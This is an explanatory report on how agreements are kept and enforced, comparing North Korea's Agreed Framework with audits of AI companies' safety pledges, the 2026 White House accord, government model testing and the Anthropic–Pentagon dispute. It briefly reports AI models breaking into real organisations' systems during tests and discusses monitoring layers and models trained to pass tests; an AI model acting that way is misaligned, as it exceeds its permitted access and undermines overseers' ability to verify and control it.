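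1. North Korea would freeze its reactors and its plant for extracting plutonium, under the eyes of international inspectors. The United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the lost energy.
2. An international consortium would build a significant part of the new reactor project, but without the key nuclear components.
3. North Korea would let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had made in the past.
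4. The consortium would deliver the nuclear components.
5. North Korea would finish dismantling its old reactors by the time the new ones were complete.

At each stage, the side that had just acted still held something the other wanted. North Korea kept its past plutonium production secret until the consortium had spent heavily on construction, and the consortium withheld the nuclear components until North Korea had opened its records.

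The plan's weakness was that its most expensive step, building the reactors, was also very slow. The target date for the new reactors was 2003, but workers did not pour the first concrete for a reactor building until August 2002. South Korea and Japan, which paid for most of the project, took time to agree on their shares. North Korea objected to a South Korean reactor design. In 1996, one of its submarines ran aground in the South when it returned to pick up agents it had landed there, and the incident delayed the project further.

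The United States was late with its own obligations. Congress was reluctant to pay for the fuel oil, and deliveries often fell behind schedule. The United States had also promised to reduce trade barriers within three months, but it lifted only a few restrictions in 1995. It announced a broad easing in September 1999, after North Korea agreed to suspend long-range missile tests, and implemented it in June 2000. In effect, the United States had withheld something it promised in 1994 and used it to obtain a new concession five years later.

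North Korea used the same tactic more openly. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that a large underground site at Kumchang-ri might hold a secret reactor or plutonium plant. When the United States asked to see it, North Korea demanded $300 million. American negotiators refused to pay cash. In March 1999 North Korea agreed to let Americans visit the site, and the United States agreed to a potato-farming project and a further step towards better relations. American food aid rose from about 200,000 tonnes in 1998 to almost 700,000 tonnes in 1999.

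It is reasonable to say that North Korea sold access, because it explicitly demanded money and granted access soon after it was promised other benefits. American officials denied that the food was a payment, and some of the increase in aid might have happened anyway, since North Korea was in a famine and the United States had already been sending more.

North Korea was less clearly selling compliance. A secret reactor would have broken the agreement, but North Korea did not yet have to open undeclared sites to American inspectors. It was therefore probably selling verification it did not owe, whereas Upland demands a loan to finish a sewage works it has already promised.

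The Americans who visited in May 1999 found a large, unfinished and mostly empty set of tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site did not contain a reactor or a plutonium plant and was not well suited to either. The visit came nine months after the suspicions became public, so critics could argue that North Korea had had time to remove evidence. When access takes months to negotiate, an inspection is weak evidence about anything that could have been moved in the meantime.

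### How the Agreed Framework collapsed

By then the United States was worried about a different route to a bomb, uranium enrichment, which needs no reactor and uses equipment that is much easier to hide. In 2000 President Clinton used a waiver to keep paying for the fuel oil instead of certifying to Congress that North Korea was not seeking enrichment technology. In early 2002 President Bush also declined to certify that North Korea was complying, but he let the funding continue. For about two years, the United States did not act on its suspicions, because the freeze on plutonium was still valuable.

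The Bush administration changed course in October 2002. American officials said that in talks that month, North Korea had admitted to having an enrichment programme. North Korea later denied this. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea ended the freeze and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then said it had extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 stored fuel rods, enough for several bombs. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, the same year the consortium formally abandoned the reactors.

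North Korea did have an interest in enrichment, as it showed in 2010 when it let visiting American scientists see a working plant. It is still uncertain how far it had got by 2002, but either way, the American response put at risk the part of the agreement that was working. The United States was more careful with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, pressing its complaint for years while keeping the treaty in force. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the radar was visible to satellites and enrichment equipment was not.

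Whether tolerance was a mistake depends on what else the United States could have done. The freeze lasted eight years, and the two larger reactors never went into operation. Without the freeze, North Korea could have made far more plutonium in the 1990s. Critics reply that the delay gave the country time and money to pursue enrichment, and both claims may be true.

### Comparing the cases

| | Serbia and Kosovo | Rio Grande | North Korea |
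|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause of the shortfall | Voters' opposition and the dispute over Kosovo's status | Drought and resistance from farmers | Distrust, slow funding and suspected secret work |
| Sequence of duties | No agreed order; each waits for the other | Separate deliveries on two rivers | Alternating stages |
| Verification | A joint committee that seldom met | Joint measurement of flows | Inspectors at declared sites only |
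| Result of tolerance | Association unbuilt; much of the 2013 progress reversed | Growing debt, then a stricter annual quota | Eight-year freeze, then collapse |

Good verification affected how the Rio Grande dispute developed, although it did not prevent a shortfall. Because both governments could see how much water had arrived, the United States could set a new annual target and acknowledge when Mexico met it. In the Kosovo dispute, each government can claim that it has done its share, and the EU has no accepted figures to contradict either claim. In North Korea, inspectors could confirm the freeze at Yongbyon but could not tell whether enrichment was happening elsewhere, so the United States had to choose between trusting North Korea and acting on intelligence it could not fully prove.

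How the entitled party tolerated a breach also mattered. Mexico still owed the water it had not delivered because the treaty has a rule for carrying the debt forward, much as Downland could formally excuse a shortfall after a flood without appearing weak. Serbia and Kosovo had no comparable rule for partial or late performance, so each treated the other's delay as permission to delay too.

Dividing an exchange into stages reduces what each side can lose, but North Korea's case suggests that the stages also need to be short. The oil shipments and the nuclear freeze were quick to start and easy to stop, so they kept the agreement going for years but also let it collapse in about three months. The reactors, which were supposed to make the arrangement permanent, were still years from completion when it collapsed.

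## Audits of AI companies' safety promises to governments

Few outsiders have the kind of access to AI companies that inspectors had at Yongbyon, where they could see whether the reactor was running. Researchers checking whether companies keep their safety promises therefore rely mostly on what the companies publish. They have scored how well companies kept two sets of voluntary commitments to governments, from 2023 and 2024, and they also grade companies' safety practices more generally.

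### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The White House did not set up a system to monitor compliance.

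A year later, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies what they had done, and six replied. Its article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) rated their red-teaming as good but found that information sharing needed more work. A White House spokesperson said the government was grateful for the progress and repeated the president's call for legislation. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, warned that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

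In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a much fuller assessment. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

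The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
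| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The best score partly results from the scoring method. Half of the companies made no models that produce images or audio, and they received these points by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent. Anthropic received four of its 24 points by default, and without those indicators it would have scored 77 per cent instead of 80.

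The worst score, for model-weight security, is uncertain for a different reason. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which they give full marks in their detailed table and zero in their text. A low score is also weak evidence of poor security, since describing defences in detail may help a thief.

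A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep most of its promises and still score badly. The scoring could also be generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Amazon earned two points for information sharing by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by other leading AI companies. The six companies with the highest scores were all members.

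The first seven signatories scored an average of 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the pledges better. This would be the same selection problem von Stein found among governments that accepted the IMF's rule on payments. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the results cannot show how much the pledges changed their practices.

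### Scoring one promise

The red-teaming commitment has three indicators. The third requires a company's tests to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication, and harms to society such as bias. The table shows how Wang and colleagues scored three companies.

| Indicator | Adobe | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | No: tests its image generator, but for unclear risks | Yes: staff test its models | Yes: tests cover misuse, harms to society and national security |
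| External red-teaming | No: outsiders report flaws, but not in an organised exercise | No: no evidence found | Yes: worked with outside biosecurity experts |
| Covers the listed risks | No: no evidence found | No: no evidence on self-replication or the use of tools | Yes: covers national security, weapons, and trust and safety |
| Score | 0% | 33% | 100% |

Adobe tests its image generator, but it gets the same score as a company that tests nothing. Amazon loses the third point because it published nothing about self-replication or tools. The researchers mention neither topic when they explain why Anthropic got that point. Anthropic may still have deserved it, because they note elsewhere that it published results on autonomous replication.

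A more lenient grader might have given Adobe the first point and Amazon the third. Their scores would have risen to 33 and 67 per cent without either company doing more testing. Each point is worth only about 3 per cent of the overall score, so a few such decisions would not put Apple near OpenAI, but they could easily change the order of companies in the middle.

The overall scores weight each indicator equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts for more than three times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, which has two. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, the average score would fall from 53 to 49 per cent and Microsoft would overtake Google.

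### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do if a model had them.

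The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog organisation, graded the companies when the deadline passed. It found that ten of the 16, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly met every part of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Even the better frameworks had vague thresholds for unacceptable risk.

The companies look better if only published frameworks are counted. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an independent evaluator of AI models, included at least ten of the original 16 companies. Meta and xAI were among them, although The Midas Project had found that both fell short. The two counts are compatible because a company can publish a framework that leaves out some of what it promised. A government could therefore praise the companies by citing the ten that published something, even while a critic pointed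 to the ten that fell short.

Later counts are also hard to compare with the first because the list of signatories grew. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the deadline. No later review seems to have rescored all the original signatories. But the recommendations in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggest that at least two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), still had no full framework in mid-2026.

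### The index of July 2026

The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it designed the index to put reputational pressure on companies. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the average score used to set each company's overall grade, on a scale where C is 2.0 and B is 3.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
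|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

The index covers many practices that companies never promised to any government, such as limits on military work, so these grades are not compliance rates. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results. Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. If one of the seven experts had graded it one step higher in every area, it would probably have kept its C+.

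One of the index's findings depends much less on the grading. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Its experts called this "moving goalposts". Readers can check this finding by comparing the old and new versions of each company's policy.

### Promises that companies write themselves

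The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, but each company decided what its framework would contain. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (ETO Agora, 2024) also lets them change their approaches later if they publicly explain why. A company can therefore weaken its framework without breaking its promise to the governments.

The White House pledges have a similar weakness. OpenAI presented its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* as one way of meeting them. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require such documents by law. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its legal duties in California and the EU, and uses its main framework for practices that go beyond current law. It can presumably still change those practices as it likes.

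A minor lapse at Anthropic shows how revising a commitment can affect an audit. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally required certain tests every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and in the same month it extended the interval to six months. It explains in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that the delay had allowed better testing and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. The reason is plausible, and outsiders might never have known about the lapse if Anthropic had not reported it. But an auditor applying the new rule would find no violation even if the tests were finished almost three months after the old deadline.

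Another revision, in May 2025, narrowed the security requirements of Anthropic's stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which the company first applied that month. The safeguards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the risks the safeguards were meant to address.

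### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most disputed revision, to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The new version separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

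Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. If one company paused while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards. It cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

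Anthropic replaced its general pledge to pause with conditional pledges for highly capable models, which it defines by their ability to dramatically speed up research.

- If it has a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such a case, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.

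Neither pledge applies if Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless competitor. Anthropic itself justifies the change by arguing that this situation is likely enough to prepare for. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing in those cases, but an auditor could almost never show that it had failed to strongly consider a pause.

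The new policy is easier to check in other ways. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so anyone can see whether one is late. In some circumstances, it must also have outside experts review the report publicly. But the company can revise these duties too. In February it promised to share the full reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and in July it reduced this to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and its growth as a company. Changes need the approval of Anthropic's board, which must consult a trust that helps oversee the company, but not the consent of any government.

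Observers disagree about whether the February revision broke a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it did. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commenters argued over whether such pledges had always allowed exceptions when other companies did not pause. The Seoul text allowed Anthropic to revise its policy if it explained why, and Anthropic explained at length. Employees, customers or officials who had relied on the earlier pledge still lost something, but no audit of the Seoul commitments would count that loss as a breach.

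### OpenAI's exception for risky rivals

OpenAI had already made its promises partly dependent on what competitors do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It gave little explanation beyond the need to respond to changes among leading developers. But OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

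An outsider could check whether OpenAI had announced an adjustment. The other conditions depend mostly on OpenAI's own judgement. Its leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure the company must be that those safeguards work.

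The *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) also contains a firmer promise. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, as did many other tasks involving Astra, but some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release.

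Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether a partial pause counts as a halt and on when the company had specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI decides both. The pause was costly, and the company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work needs. This suggests a company may accept real costs under rules it wrote for itself. However, another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI had good reason to slow down even without the framework.

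OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the revision to models reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Anthropic similarly said it had restructured its policy before its models reached the higher danger levels. Both companies changed their rules around the time the rules were becoming burdensome to follow.

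This timing fits both older explanations for non-compliance. Chayes and Chayes would point out that the companies wrote rules for models that did not yet exist and later found some of those rules unclear or impossible to carry out. Downs and colleagues would expect a company to abandon a deep promise once keeping it meant losing ground to competitors. Anthropic gives reasons of both kinds, so its explanation does not show which mattered more. Better evidence would be a company that kept a pledge even though it lost ground to rivals that went ahead, or one that dropped a pledge it could have kept without losing much ground.

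More precise promises would at least make a breach easier to recognise. In November 2026 OpenAI published safeguards for three stages of a model's development. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include a system that can stop a model's output during research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. An auditor could time this, but only with access to OpenAI's research systems.

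## Case reports: agreements between governments and AI companies

Outside auditors may soon get some of that access, because six AI companies promised, in a September 2026 accord with President Trump, to hire them. Governments also have agreements to test developers' models before release and contracts to use them. One of those contracts led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that is still in the courts.

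### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 pledges, are not on the list.

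Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
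4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

All of these commitments fall on the companies, whose engineers, safety staff and directors have to carry them out. They are owed to the government only in a loose sense, since the companies also made them to customers and the public. Trump called the accord "morally binding". As the National Law Review points out, it has no penalties and no supervising agency, and the companies need not publish the auditors' reports. The government can ask about progress, but the accord gives it no right to inspect anything.

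Some of the promises add little to earlier ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. For these two companies, much of the accord may be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. It could require more of xAI, which had received an F for its safety practices in July.

The four layers may also provide fewer than four separate checks. Suppose the controls, the internal team and the auditor each miss 30 per cent of serious faults. If they work independently, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, get past all three. But if the team and the auditor see only what the controls record, they cannot find faults the controls missed, and 30 per cent get through. The board committee reads the others' reports, so it is unlikely to find anything new.

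*AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Someone had misconfigured the test machines so that they were online, and three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents were in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its records. An auditor who read only the test instructions would have concluded that the models were isolated.

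### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The White House then published five commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them with their deadlines, none of which has passed yet. The White House has not explained how it will judge compliance, so the last two columns of the table give one reasonable interpretation, and others are possible.

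| Deadline | Commitment | What would count | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Named staff with access to training and test records, separate from those who run the controls | A new title for an existing team with no new access |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract with a defined scope and access to systems | An announcement that talks with an auditor have begun |
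| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | A public document with a date for each control | A list of aims without dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Written standards that staff already apply to current models | A draft, or standards for future models only |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | A meeting of independent directors who have seen evidence | A meeting with only a summary from management |

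The companies could meet the first three deadlines almost entirely through paperwork. They must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. In January the White House could therefore report that all six companies had hired auditors, while a critic could report that no auditor had finished. Both reports would be accurate, as were the two counts of who had kept the Seoul commitments.

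The board review is the weakest item. Reuters quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January. A company whose committee meets in March can reply that it only promised to aim for January. The roadmap is the easiest item for outsiders to check because the companies have to announce it. To check the rest, outsiders would need to see the contracts, the standards and the minutes.

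### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the promises?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company may be deceiving customers if it tells them an independent auditor checks its models when none does, even if it made that promise voluntarily. Brinsa, a commentator on AI governance, argues that companies' voluntary safety statements could become evidence in such cases. If so, a voluntary commitment would carry legal risk even if its text doesn't mention any.

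The FTC has already proposed applying this power to AI companies' promises, though on a different subject. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* describes a draft policy from July 2026 under which a company could face action if it promised a neutral chatbot and then secretly steered it towards a political view. Mint also reports doubts that the agency's legal powers extend as far as its political language implies.

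Some safety promises would probably be much easier to enforce than others. The FTC could fairly easily prove that a company had no auditor, but it would find it much harder to prove that "robust" controls were not robust, or that customers cared about the promise. Civil penalties generally require a company to have broken an earlier order or a specific rule, so a first case might end only in an order to stop the deception. Companies could also protect themselves by promising less.

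Critics of the accord want legislation instead. In KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, calls the accord "no substitute for hard law" and points out that new generations of models are now only weeks apart. A deception case could take far longer. Robinson's view is compatible with Brinsa's, because the FTC might punish a company for a false statement about safety controls but could not make it adopt them. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

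The FTC also confirmed on 30 September, one day after the signing, that it was investigating the companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). But ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports that the investigation began in the summer, so it cannot have been a response to a breach of the accord. The agency was preparing legal demands for documents and testimony. The investigation involves METR, which companies have hired to investigate their safety incidents, among other organisations. The agency had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

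Whatever its purpose, the investigation gives the government leverage, because the government can press or drop it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that follows up on the accord. He could in principle go easier on a company in one role because it had been helpful in the other. No published evidence shows that he has done so.

### Testing models before release

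The accord leaves testing to the companies and their auditors, but governments have also arranged to test models themselves. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the government's standards agency, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies were to study the models' risks and how to reduce them. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

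Under these agreements, the company must give the government's testers access to its models, and the staff preparing a launch must provide that access early enough for testing to be useful. The testers can check whether they received a model, but they may find it hard to tell whether it is the version the public will get. They can advise the company to delay a release, but the agreements give them no power to block it.

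Both governments have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, which are now the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. The Trump administration also cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the federal government, according to KSL. That left American testers more dependent on the companies' consent.

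In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), which created a new voluntary review. It provides for government access to a model up to 30 days before its public release, and the National Security Agency is to develop classified tests of hacking skills. If model generations are only weeks apart, a 30-day review would be a considerable delay, and companies would have a strong reason to ask for a shorter one.

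The detailed terms are secret. Officials discussed them on 4 August with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported the same day that the White House had no plans to publish them. In September a coalition asked Trump to release them in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

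Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the classified tests could train a model to pass them. But the government could publish how much access companies have agreed to give it and which models it has tested without revealing the tests. Outsiders cannot now raise what Koremenos and Raustiala call a fire alarm, because they do not know what the companies promised.

The clearest recent example of early access is in the court papers from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it made its Mythos model available outside the company in April 2026, and it later gave government partners access. A briefing is weaker verification than a test because the company chooses what to present.

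Each side can hold something back. A company could hand over a model late or limit what testers may do with it. The government could refuse to share classified information about threats, which a company would need to understand some of the risks. These are inferences from what each side controls, and no published record shows either side using such tactics to bargain.

The government's ability to test is also in doubt. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports concerns in the industry that the American centre lacks the expertise and money to examine the most complex models. The three companies are planning their own body, which would set benchmarks for their public safety commitments and help developers test models. The companies may be right about the centre, but they would also gain influence over the standards if their body replaced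 it.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon had agreed

In the third case, the safety promise bound the government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for tasks such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could select and attack a target without human control. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

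Anthropic therefore had to supply the Pentagon with a working model, and the Pentagon had to respect the two limits, which applied to military users and contractors. Anthropic could not see their prompts, so it could not check whether they complied. It also could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Anthropic could refuse to supply later models, and the Pentagon could switch to another supplier.

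The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to change its terms to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause.

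### The designation as leverage

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

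Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March.

Talks were still under way on 4 March, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him revised contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The continued talks suggest that at least some officials still saw the dispute as a negotiation. The case also meets a fairly demanding test for leverage, because Hegseth had said explicitly what Anthropic must concede to avoid the penalty.

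Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. Hegseth's announcement of the ban alarmed customers, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. Government lawyers later described a narrower ban than he had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

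The Pentagon gave reasons beyond bargaining. Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty by keeping control over lawful military uses of an essential technology. A commander could reasonably worry about this, but the department could have addressed it by switching to another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do.

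### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Risk defined in the law | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
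| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model the Pentagon was using. The government eventually argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version before delivery. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

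The D.C. Circuit appeals court read the facts differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Judge Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

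The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) says the majority counted this training as "manipulation" even without a bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the other law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

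The wording of the laws allows both rulings to stand, but they conflict over the government's motive. The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, while other agencies can still buy it. If the appeals ruling stands, any developer that trains safety limits into a model risks the same treatment when it sells to the government.

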